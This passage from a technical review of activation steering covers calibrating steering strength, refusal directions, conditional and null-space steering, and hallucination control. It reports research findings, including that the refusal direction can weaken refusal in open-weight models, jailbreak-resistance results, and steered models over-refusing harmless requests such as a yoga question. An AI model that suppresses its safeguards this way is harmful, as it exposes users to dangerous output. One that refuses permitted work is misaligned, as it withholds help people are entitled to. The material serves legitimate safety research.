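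On unrelated questions, steering raises some scores and lowers others at random, and these changes mostly cancel. They don't cancel completely because the exponential that turns a model's scores into probabilities magnifies an increase more than it shrinks an equal decrease. Suppose two wrong answers each start with a weight of 1, and steering raises one score by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. Their combined weight goes from 2 to e^0.2 + e^−0.2, or 2.04, a rise of 2%. If the changes are 0.4 instead, the rise is 8%, so doubling the steering strength does about four times the damage.

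The full results are two bounds:

alignment ≥ tanh(Δλα/2 + arctanh B₀)

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c(1 + kα²))

B₀ and P₀ are the alignment and helpfulness of the unsteered model, λ is how far the final activation moves per unit of strength, and c and k are constants that depend on the model and the question. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. (The paper's main statement of the alignment bound omits the division by 2, but the proof includes it.)

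The helpfulness bound gives a minimum for how much steering reduces helpfulness, but no maximum, so the claim that weak steering reduces it only slightly rests on the experiments. The bound also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens considered. With ten tokens, that probability is 80%.

In experiments, Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist responses, and the chat version towards them. Behaviour followed the S-shaped curve in both models, and a strength of 2.5 flipped the score from negative to positive. With the same vectors, the probability of correct answers to law, genetics and computer science questions peaked near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola, with only a modest loss at 2.5. Programming performance followed a similar curve. The theory predicts the shapes of these curves better than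 the sizes of the effects. Fitting the alignment curve gave values of 0.5 to 3 for Δλ, while estimating it from the model's internals gave 0.1 to 0.4.

To see what the theory implies, suppose a developer puts both effects on one scale and finds a gain of 0.20α and a loss of 0.05α² at steering strength α. The net benefit, 0.20α − 0.05α², is highest at a strength of 2, where a gain of 0.4 minus a loss of 0.2 leaves 0.2. At a strength of 4, the gain and the loss are both 0.8, so the net benefit is zero, and beyond that steering does more harm than good. The best strength depends on how the developer weighs the two effects, and it falls to 1 if the loss counts double.

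Alignment rises linearly with the steering strength α, and the helpfulness bound follows a parabola, only when α is moderate. Alignment levels off as it approaches 1, and if it starts very close to −1, it barely changes at first. At large α, the change in the final activation is no longer proportional to α, and the helpfulness bound shrinks as 1/α².

The theory has a more serious gap for refusal, because it covers only questions unrelated to the concept being steered. A harmless question about killing a Python process is closely related to refusal, so a refusal vector's effect on it is unlikely to be random. Over-refusal could then rise in direct proportion to the strength, with no range near zero where the increase is negligible.

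### How the prompt changes the effect of a given strength

The prompt affects the behaviour too, so the same strength can have very different results in different contexts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering and prompting as two ways of shifting a model's belief in a concept, such as the idea that it is playing a narcissist. Steering changes how plausible the concept is before the model considers any evidence, and examples in the prompt supply the evidence. The two effects add up:

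log odds = aα + b + γNᵏ

The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of the concept divided by the probability of its opposite, so zero means a probability of 50%. The constant b is the starting belief, a is the effect of one unit of strength, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The exponent k is below 1, so each extra example adds less than the one before.

With invented values of a = 2 and b = −4 and no examples in the prompt, strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the behaviour 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of the time. Equal increases in strength therefore change the frequency of the behaviour by unequal amounts. If the prompt already contains examples that add 2 units of evidence, a strength of 1 produces the behaviour 50% of the time rather than 12%.

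Wolf and colleagues' alignment bound turns out to be the same curve when rewritten as a probability, with Δλ in the place of a.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say statements typical of five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist, while varying the steering strength and putting up to 128 examples in the prompt. For strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the model to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

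This makes intermediate rates hard to calibrate. A target of 50% falls on the steepest part of the curve, where a slightly higher strength or a few more examples can switch the model from mostly one behaviour to mostly the other. Small changes have less effect near extreme targets such as 2% or 98%.

The formula describes averages over many prompts, not individual answers, and it works only over a limited range of strengths. The range was −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Outside such a range, the behaviour stops rising steadily with strength. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

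### Finding a strength in practice

Neither theory gives the constants in advance, so developers usually run a sweep. They try a range of strengths on validation prompts that weren't used to compute the vector, and measure the target behaviour and the coherence of the answers at each strength. It makes sense to start with widely spaced values, including zero and some negative ones, and then add more where the behaviour changes fastest. The final score should come from a separate set of prompts, because the chosen strength may have done well on the validation set partly by luck.

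A developer who wants as much of a behaviour as possible can search for the largest strength that keeps the text coherent. Suppose average coherence must be at least 75 out of 100, the level Jin and colleagues required. If a strength of 4 scores 90 and a strength of 8 scores 50, the developer tries 6 next, then 7 if 6 passes. This takes fewer trials than a full sweep but assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength increases. The largest coherent strength may also be well above the most useful one. In the example with a best strength of 2, the text might still be fluent at 4, where steering has no net benefit.

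Fluent text can also hide a change in what the model is inclined to say. One way to catch this is to measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the next token with and without steering:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability without steering, q is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero if steering doesn't change the probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and steering moves their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the KL divergence is 0.04. If it moves them to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.12.

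A KL filter averages this number over ordinary, harmless prompts and discards any setting with a mean above 0.1. The first of those two changes would pass and the second would fail. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, like the loss in Wolf and colleagues' theory, so a setting just under the limit can be strengthened only slightly before it fails. A low average can hide a few badly affected prompts, and a check on the first token of each answer will miss damage that builds up later.

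### Adjusting the strength at each step

All of these methods pick one strength and keep it. An agent working through a long task may need different strengths at different steps, or none at all. Agent MechSuits, the system that Luo and colleagues built for command-line agents, chooses again each time:

1. Before each action, a linear probe reads the activation of the last input token and predicts whether the agent is about to do something harmful. If not, the agent continues unsteered.
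2. If the probe raises a flag, a separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, proposes a strength. The system adds a vector that changes only the ten activation coordinates with the most influence on the probe, and the agent generates a candidate action.
3. The controller scores the candidate from 0 to 10 for safety and for usefulness, then tries another strength. Safety makes up 60% of the combined score.
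4. The search ends when the controller is satisfied or the score stops improving, and the agent takes the best action found.

The search took about eight attempts per flagged step. The best strength averaged 1.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.89 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 59.04 in Gemma-2-9B. These averages differ by up to 36-fold under the same method, which is a strong reason not to copy a strength from one model to another.

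The system cut the share of harmful actions the agents carried out from 73.8% to 16.7% in Llama, from 91.3% to 4.4% in Qwen and from 92.9% to 14.3% in Gemma. But it also increased broken output, from 2.4% to 28.3% in Llama, from 4.4% to 13.0% in Qwen and from zero to 14.3% in Gemma. The Gemma percentages are rough because that test had at most 14 harmful steps. On benign tasks that the unsteered agents had completed, the protected agents still succeeded 91% to 96% of the time.

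Luo and colleagues did not test a fixed strength, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from adjusting it. A random direction with the same strength search also reduced harmful actions, to 40.0% in Llama and 30.4% in Qwen. Some of the improvement therefore comes from simply disturbing the model, and some probably comes from generating about eight candidates and picking the safest. The results in Llama were also fragile, since using 5 or 15 coordinates instead of 10 left harmful actions at around 60%.

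### Recognising a wrong setting

When steering has no visible effect, the strength may be too low or the layer may be wrong. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically works at only one or a few layers. In Luo and colleagues' tests, steering at the worst layer left 34.8% of harmful actions in Qwen, compared with 4.4% at the chosen layer. Checking the probability of the target response helps distinguish the two problems. If it is rising but still low, the model is on the flat part of the curve and stronger steering may work. If it does not change, a different layer or a better vector is more likely to help.

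Repetition usually means that the steering is too strong, which can also make the model drift into text that has little to do with the prompt. In Vu and Nguyen's tests, two 3-billion-parameter models produced incoherent text over a wide range of rotation angles, and Qwen2.5-3B sometimes inserted refusals in Chinese in response to English prompts. Rotating only the activations that already pointed towards refusal made the text much more stable. Perplexity alone is a poor measure of repetition, because a recurring phrase is easy to predict. Dang and Ngo also count repeated four-word sequences and measure how well the text compresses, since repetitive text compresses unusually well.

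Truncation, where the answer stops mid-sentence, is easier to miss. An agent that breaks off before giving a command does no harm, so a safety score can improve even as the model stops working properly. Luo and colleagues had their controller treat gibberish as extremely dangerous and still saw many broken outputs. Evaluations need to count broken outputs separately from refusals.

When steering moves the behaviour the wrong way, the cause is often a sign error. Luo and colleagues' method for picking coordinates does not determine which sign is safer, so they chose the sign by inspecting training examples. With the sign flipped, the Llama agent took all 16 actions it had previously refused. Overshooting can also cause a reversal. A large enough rotation returns the model to its original behaviour, and the effect of addition can turn back once the strength leaves its working range. Testing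 both signs at several strengths distinguishes the two causes, because a sign error reverses the behaviour even at small strengths, while overshooting does so only at large ones.

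## Adjusting refusal

The evidence that steering along a single direction works is strongest for refusal. Making a model refuse more is easy, but it is hard to do so without also making it refuse harmless requests. The main methods differ in which prompts they steer and how strongly they steer each one.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. They computed the difference between each model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's answer. For each model they kept the vector that performed best on separate validation prompts. Adding it at the layer it came from made the models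 refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga can strain the body. The same direction can also be used to weaken refusal, which is a risk for any model with public weights.

The direction's meaning is less clear. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and allow that it may represent harm or danger instead. They call their result an existence proof and leave the best way to extract the direction to later work.

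### Why uniform steering raises both refusal rates

The arithmetic of difference in means explains the yoga answer. If m₁ is the average harmful activation and m₀ the average harmless one, the refusal vector is m₁ − m₀. Adding it at strength 1 to the average harmless activation gives

m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) = m₁

so the later layers receive roughly what they normally receive for a harmful request.

Weaker steering has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's position along the direction reaches 6. An openly harmful request sits at 10, a disguised one at 3, a question about killing a Python process at 4 and an ordinary question at 0. The developer has to add 3 to make the model refuse the disguised request, but this moves the Python question to 7, so the model refuses that too. Adding the same amount to every prompt never changes their order, so no steering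 strength makes the model refuse the disguised request and still answer the Python question. Real models don't have such a sharp cutoff on one number, but tuning α alone may fail for the same reason.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 refusal directions, each from a different kind of request that a model might decline. Some kinds were harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the assumption that the model is human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions are clearly different.

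They then steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B along each direction, using 100 prompts that the models should refuse and 100 that they shouldn't. They had built the test set so that each unsteered model responded correctly to 50% of the prompts. After steering, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% in all 33 combinations of model and direction.

Most of those scores are weak evidence because the steering was so strong that the models refused nearly everything, which automatically gives a score of about 50%. The few cases where the models refused less are more informative, and there too the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts moved together. Along the direction for incomplete requests, Llama refused 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the harmless ones, and Qwen refused 50% and 47%.

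The choice of direction did change the wording of refusals. Vectors from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some vectors from harmful requests produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. A developer could use this to choose the style of a refusal, though claiming to be confused by a clear question would be misleading.

### How many dimensions refusal needs

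If one direction is too blunt, a developer might try several at once. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* measures how many are needed. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that control it reliably. Control should improve with each added direction up to that number and then level off, both when steering brings the behaviour on and when it suppresses it. With k directions, the addition formula becomes

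h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

with a separate strength for each direction.

The study covers two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 200 contrast pairs for each kind. For refusal that comes from safety training, each pair contrasts a harmful request with a harmless one. For refusal in general contexts, each pair contrasts a refusal with a helpful answer to the same harmless question. A larger model was instructed to write these responses, and a judge model checked them.

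The researchers built sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in three ways:

- K-means sorts the 200 activation differences into k clusters and uses the average of each cluster. With one cluster, this is the ordinary difference in means.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the k directions that account for most of the differences.
- Principal component analysis does much the same after subtracting the average difference.

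They tested addition on 50 harmless questions and suppression on four sets of 50 prompts, which combined harmful or harmless questions with different instructions to refuse. The models answered each prompt three times. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the intended change and was still coherent.

For refusal learned in safety training, adding a single direction had close to the maximum effect in both Qwen and Llama, and a single direction was also enough to suppress refusal. Using more directions added little, and suppressing with three or five began to damage coherence in Qwen. K-means, SVD and principal component analysis (PCA) all produced directions that worked in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama. It may have failed because it subtracts the average difference, which is what the difference-in-means method uses.

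Even five dimensions did not capture refusal in general contexts. In Llama, steerability mostly levelled off after three K-means directions, yet suppression failed in all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, suppression changed the refusals but badly damaged coherence. Directions taken from safety refusal also did little to reduce general refusal. Joad and colleagues similarly found that, with the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

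The contrast between the two kinds of refusal is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The study reads each activation at the last token of the example, which is the end of the request for safety refusal and the end of a finished answer for general refusal. The decision to refuse comes long before the end of the answer, so some of the extra complexity of general refusal may reflect how answers end. The tests of general refusal also instructed the model to refuse every request, so suppressing refusal meant making the model disobey. Steering along five dimensions failed, but the study doesn't rule out that ten would work.

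This suggests that developers can use one vector to control safety refusals without much effect on other kinds. A customer-service bot told to decline questions about other companies' products would probably still decline them after a developer changed its safety refusals. If it declined too many of those questions, the developer would need a separate control, and nobody has a reliable one.

### Several directions for the same behaviour

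Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many directions can control refusal. They looked for cones, sets of directions made by mixing a few basis vectors in any non-negative amounts. A cone with basis vectors b₁ and b₂ also contains 0.3b₁ + 0.7b₂, for example. They kept the basis vectors at right angles so that none could duplicate another, and tested 256 vectors from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tried.

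This is compatible with the one-dimensional result. Any single vector in the five-dimensional cone can adjust refusal, so a developer does not need five controls.

Evidence suggests that such different vectors have the same effect because they act through largely the same connections inside the model. Cheng and colleagues compared difference in means with two kinds of vector learned by optimisation, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections identified for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. A developer could still use the vector that disturbs other behaviours least, but having several to choose from would not by itself separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

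### Judging harm and refusing are separate

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it.

Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so the team used the models' mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the instruction, the representations of harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to those of other harmless prompts. At the last formatting token, they were closer to those of refused prompts. So, on average, the models represented these prompts as harmless even though they refused them.

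A direction for harmfulness, extracted at the first position, had a cosine of about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2. Adding either one could produce refusals, so the team designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They followed each request by asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction moved Qwen2's replies from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The refusal direction might favour "No" whatever the question, because the word can itself express refusal. That fits the team's interpretation that the refusal direction mostly carries surface signals of declining and does not change the model's assessment of harm.

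If this is right, over-refusal is often a failure to act on information that the model already has. A control could read the harmfulness signal and use it to decide when to push on refusal. Zhao and colleagues built the first half of such a control, a detector called Latent Guard. For each prompt it computes

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful centre) − cos(h, harmless centre)]

and labels the prompt harmful if the score is positive. The two centres are average activations, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

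Latent Guard was better at recognizing harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused than at catching harmful requests they had accepted, where a safety control matters most. It correctly classified 100% of the wrongly refused prompts in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, scored 84.4%, 50.0% and 50.0% on the corresponding prompts. Among plainly worded harmful requests that the models had accepted, Latent Guard caught 93.9% in Llama 2 but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2.

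### Steering only when a test says so

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) applies a refusal steering vector v only to certain kinds of prompts, which it detects with the help of a condition vector c.

1. Build c from prompts. For harmfulness, the team generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories and paired each with a harmless Alpaca instruction. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and took the main direction of variation in the combined set.
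2. Build v from answers. The team attached 100 typical openings of refusals and 100 openings of compliant answers to 100 ordinary instructions, and compared the activations on those openings.
3. Search for the layer and the threshold that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts.
4. When a new prompt arrives, measure how much of its activation h lies along c, as the cosine between h and the projection of h onto c. If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. (In practice the team also squashes the projection with a tanh function.)
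5. If the result is on the harmful side of the threshold, add αv from then on. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

The formula is h′ = h + gαv, where g is 1 when the test condition is met and 0 otherwise. Harmful prompts can fall above or below the threshold, depending on the layer, so the search in step 3 also determines which side triggers steering. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, a similarity below 0.048 at layer 7 triggers steering.

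The team tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that it had not used for extraction.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These are large gains in safety with small rises in wrongful refusal. But the harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which are an easy test because few of them would resemble a harmful request the way XSTest's prompts do.

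Developers can also adjust the threshold, which changes how many prompts trigger the gate. Lee and colleagues mention this but don't explore it. The threshold may be better than the strength for calibration, because prompts that don't trigger the gate get the same answers they would have got without steering. If a developer sets the threshold so that the gate fires on 1% of harmless prompts, steering can add at most one percentage point to over-refusal, whatever the strength.

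Gates can also encode rules. The team made separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them with "or". They could also reverse a test, so that a health assistant refuses everything that does not look like a health question. Reversal worked better for subjects distinct from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions. Rules that added refusal for one category while removing it for another sometimes interfered with each other.

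### AlphaSteer

A gate of this kind either applies the full push or none. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a matrix that computes a different push for each activation. The push should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

1. Record the activations of many harmless prompts, each at its last token.
2. Find the directions in which those activations have almost no component. Together these make up the null space of the harmless activations. The matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and discards the rest, so Ph is close to zero when h comes from a harmless prompt.
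3. Fit a second matrix, M, by regression on harmful prompts, so that MPh is as close as possible to r. A penalty on large entries limits overfitting.
4. During generation, use h′ = h + λMPh, where λ is the strength.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and harmless prompts vary only in the first, as in (3, 0) and (5, 0). P then keeps only the second number. It maps a harmless prompt at (5, 0) to (0, 0), so steering adds nothing. It maps a harmful prompt at (3, 2) to (0, 2), which M turns into r. A prompt at (3, 1) gets half of r. Steering therefore gets gradually stronger as a prompt moves away from the range of the harmless examples.

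Real activations have no perfect null space, so the team treats the directions in which harmless prompts vary least as if the variation were zero. The bigger worry is that the examples in step 1 may not cover every kind of harmless prompt. Prompts like those examples get no push, but an unusual harmless prompt, perhaps in a language or format missing from them, may have a component in the null space and get pushed towards refusal.

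### Removing a false-refusal direction

Another approach edits the vector instead of using a gate. It assumes that the refusal vector combines several reasons for refusing, some of which apply to harmless prompts. If one component is associated with false refusals, subtracting it should leave a vector that mainly affects responses to harmful requests.

1. Compute the refusal vector r as usual.
2. Find a direction f, of length 1, associated with refusing harmless prompts. One natural contrast is between harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers.
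3. Subtract the shared part: r′ = r − (r · f)f.
4. Apply r′ to every prompt.

With r = (3, 2) and f = (0, 1), the corrected vector is (3, 0). The ranking of prompts by how readily the model refuses them now depends only on their first coordinate. This method can therefore change the ranking, which changing the strength along r cannot do.

Sheng and colleagues tested one such method, which they call Surgical, after work by Wang and colleagues in 2024. They compared it with conditional steering, AlphaSteer and the plain refusal vector. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of jailbreak attempts the model resisted, averaged over seven published attacks using 100 harmful questions. The second is the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts it answered.

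| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48 / 92 | 21 / 97 | 25 / 82 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100 / 4 | 100 / 72 | 99 / 6 |
| Surgical | 83 / 62 | 80 / 72 | 42 / 88 |
| Conditional steering | 81 / 90 | 67 / 94 | 73 / 76 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 / 91 | 97 / 96 | 98 / 79 |

(Three of the Llama averages for attacks are about 1 to 3 points lower than the mean of the seven separate rates. The difference is too small to affect AlphaSteer's lead, but it would put conditional steering level with Surgical.)

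The plain refusal vector is useless as a control at this strength, even in Qwen, where it scored 72%. The same steered Qwen model solved only 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, so many of its "answers" on XSTest were probably of little use.

Surgical lowered over-refusal below the unsteered level in Gemma but gave little protection. In Llama, it raised the share of safe prompts that went unanswered from 8% to 38%, a poor result for a method meant to prevent false refusals. However, that result comes from a rival team's tests, in which the method also had to strengthen refusal.

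Conditional steering kept most of its XSTest score but scored 0% on both mathematics benchmarks in all three models. Sheng and colleagues think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. Neither XSTest nor the earlier test on harmless Alpaca instructions had revealed this failure. A gate needs testing on every kind of prompt its users will send, including those unrelated to safety.

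AlphaSteer has the best results in the table. It lost 1 to 3 points on XSTest (three to seven of the 250 prompts) and stayed within 2 points of the unsteered models on the harder mathematics benchmark. It did worst with Llama on requests written in cipher, resisting 63% of them. The attacks all predate the method, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. The team has also not established how it performs on larger models.

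### A day of a million prompts

Percentages don't show how much more common harmless prompts are than harmful ones. In a hypothetical day of 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 are harmful. Without steering, the model complies with 20% of the harmful prompts and refuses 2% of the harmless ones.

Uniform steering cuts harmful compliance from 20% to 5% and raises over-refusal from 2% to 4%. With 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones, it prevents 150 harmful replies but adds 19,980 wrongful refusals, or about 133 for every harmful reply prevented.

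A gate that fires on 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones would apply steering to 950 harmful and 9,990 harmless prompts. If these prompts respond to steering as the others do, gated steering would prevent about 143 harmful replies (95% of 150) and add about 200 wrongful refusals (2% of 9,990).

Steering probably would not affect the harmless prompts that trigger the gate in the same way as the others. Their activations resemble those of harmful prompts, so the model is likely to be close to refusing them already, and steering might make it refuse far more than 2% of them. In the worst case the model would refuse all 9,990, which is still only half the damage of uniform steering. The 50 harmful prompts that the gate misses are likely to be well disguised, and the model tends to answer such prompts when it is not steered. If steering would have stopped all 50, the gated version prevents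 only 100 harmful replies.

| Control | Harmful replies prevented | Extra wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform steering | 150 | 19,980 |
| Gate, if flagged prompts react like the rest | 143 | 200 |
| Gate, worst case | 100 | 9,990 |

Lee and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. Over-refusal rose by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points in their three models, which would mean roughly 8,000 to 22,000 extra wrongful refusals on the invented day. If every harmful prompt that a model did not refuse counts as a harmful reply, the models would make 22 to 49 extra wrongful refusals for each harmful reply prevented. The estimate is rough, because a rise of 0.8 points on 500 test prompts is only four prompts. Whether the trade is worth it depends on the harm. Many developers would accept 49 wrongful refusals to stop one person getting help with a weapon, but fewer would accept that many to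 stop a rude joke.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which becomes part of the text they continue from. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects refusal steering in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Researchers found that the decision to refuse depends on both the model's activations and its written reasoning. Steering had a limited effect when the model's original reasoning stayed in place, and a much larger one when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. Steering only the final answer is therefore less effective, because the reasoning already written still influences that answer. Part of the effect also persisted through the new reasoning after steering stopped, so turning steering off does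 not fully restore the model's original behavior while that reasoning is still in the context.

The team studied one model and steered it only away from refusal. Reasoning that has already reached a decision to help would probably resist steering towards refusal in the same way, but they did not test this.

Reasoning also makes refusals harder to count. On 50 hand-labelled responses, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognised only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier recognised 84%. A developer who uses phrase search to tune a reasoning model could measure an over-refusal rate of 2% when the true rate is almost three times as high.

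## Adjusting hallucination and abstention

Refusal is a single recognisable behaviour, even if it can have several causes, whereas hallucination covers several failures with different remedies. Steering that reduces one of these failures can increase another. Steering can also reduce the number of wrong answers just by making the model answer fewer questions, without making it more accurate on those it still answers.

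### Kinds of hallucination

An intrinsic hallucination is a claim that contradicts the text in the model's prompt. For example, a model's summary of a report might give a company's profit as £5 million when the figure in the report is £3 million. A reader can catch this error by checking the report. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that neither the prompt nor the training data supports, such as an invented prize in an otherwise accurate biography.

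A model often produces an unsupported fact when it answers a question it lacks the information to answer. Abstention is appropriate when the model cannot answer the question at all. If the only problem is an unsupported detail, such as a prize in a biography, the model only needs to leave out that detail.

*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), tests intrinsic hallucination with three sets of prompts. In the first set, each prompt contains a passage that states something false, and the model must answer from the passage anyway. In the second, the passage contradicts itself and the model must point this out. In the third, the passage lacks the answer and the model must abstain. The benchmark tests extrinsic hallucination with factual questions drawn from Wikipedia.

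A vector that helps with one of these tasks can hurt another. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the faithful answer is "Rome", so a vector that pushes towards true statements would make the model do worse. A vector that pushes towards relying on the passage would help there, but it might stop the model from detecting a passage that contradicts itself. Increasing abstention would help when the answer is missing but cause errors when the passage supplies one.

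### Whether truth is one direction

Capturing even factual truth may take more than one direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But the probes failed on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. They scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

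A probe trained on every kind of truth at once did well on all of them, so a general truth direction seems to exist, but steering along it did not help. The team tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the gap between the log probability of the right answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

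Both effects are tiny. A gain of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. The effect was smallest on the questions that matter for hallucination, where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The better directions mostly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers it already favoured.

### Results in SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues measure effectiveness as the share of the remaining gap that steering closes:

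effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The score is the proportion of prompts on which the model does not hallucinate. If steering raises it from 60% to 70%, effectiveness is 0.10/0.40, or 25%.

Extrinsic hallucination was essentially unsteerable in Gemma-2-2B and the Qwen-2.5 models. But in Llama-3.1-8B, both contrastive activation addition and a method based on principal components improved accuracy by roughly 50% over baseline. The principal-component vector also reduced the other kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the context, while contrastive activation addition increased it.

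Intrinsic hallucination responded better to steering, though results varied by model. Methods based on principal components reduced it substantially in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In Gemma-2-2B, conditional steering with a difference-in-means direction cut hallucinations on self-contradictory passages by 54.5%. When applied unconditionally, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average in Gemma.

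Siu and colleagues suggest as one explanation that hallucination does not lie along a single axis of meaning. This fits the results, but they did not test it separately. For now, success in one model is poor evidence that the same method will work in another.

### Truthfulness in attention heads

In 2023, Li and colleagues doubled Alpaca's truthfulness score with a method called inference-time intervention. The method trains a linear probe on each attention head to separate true answers from false ones. It then selects the heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their outputs towards values associated with true answers while the model generates text.

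Truthfulness scores should be read alongside informativeness scores, because an answer can be truthful without being informative. *REAL* (2025) introduces a method for choosing where to steer. When this method selected the attention heads for inference-time intervention in Llama 2 7B Chat, a judge model rated 77.6% of the answers truthful but only 27.6% informative. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 80.6% and 39.8%.

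Inference-time intervention also applies the same strength to every answer. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that this can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and proposes steering only the generations that need it.

Anthropic's hallucination persona vector should mainly represent a willingness to invent facts, because the contrasting prompts used to derive it differ only in their instructions about inventing facts, while the model's knowledge stays the same. Subtracting the vector could make a model more willing to admit ignorance, but there is little reason to expect it to supply a missing fact.

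### Unknown entities and abstention

Some directions represent whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) cites earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that a circuit makes the model decline to answer by default and that features for known entities switch this circuit off. If those features activate for a name the model has little information about, the model gives a made-up answer.

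Itai and colleagues extracted three directions from Qwen3-4B, one for each of three reasons to abstain. They built contrast pairs that share a template and differ only in the part that should trigger abstention:

- For an unknown entity, "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", which does not exist, against the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- For an ambiguous question, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" against the same question about the 2006 film.
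- For harm, a request for instructions on picking a front-door lock against one for drafting a weekly meal plan.

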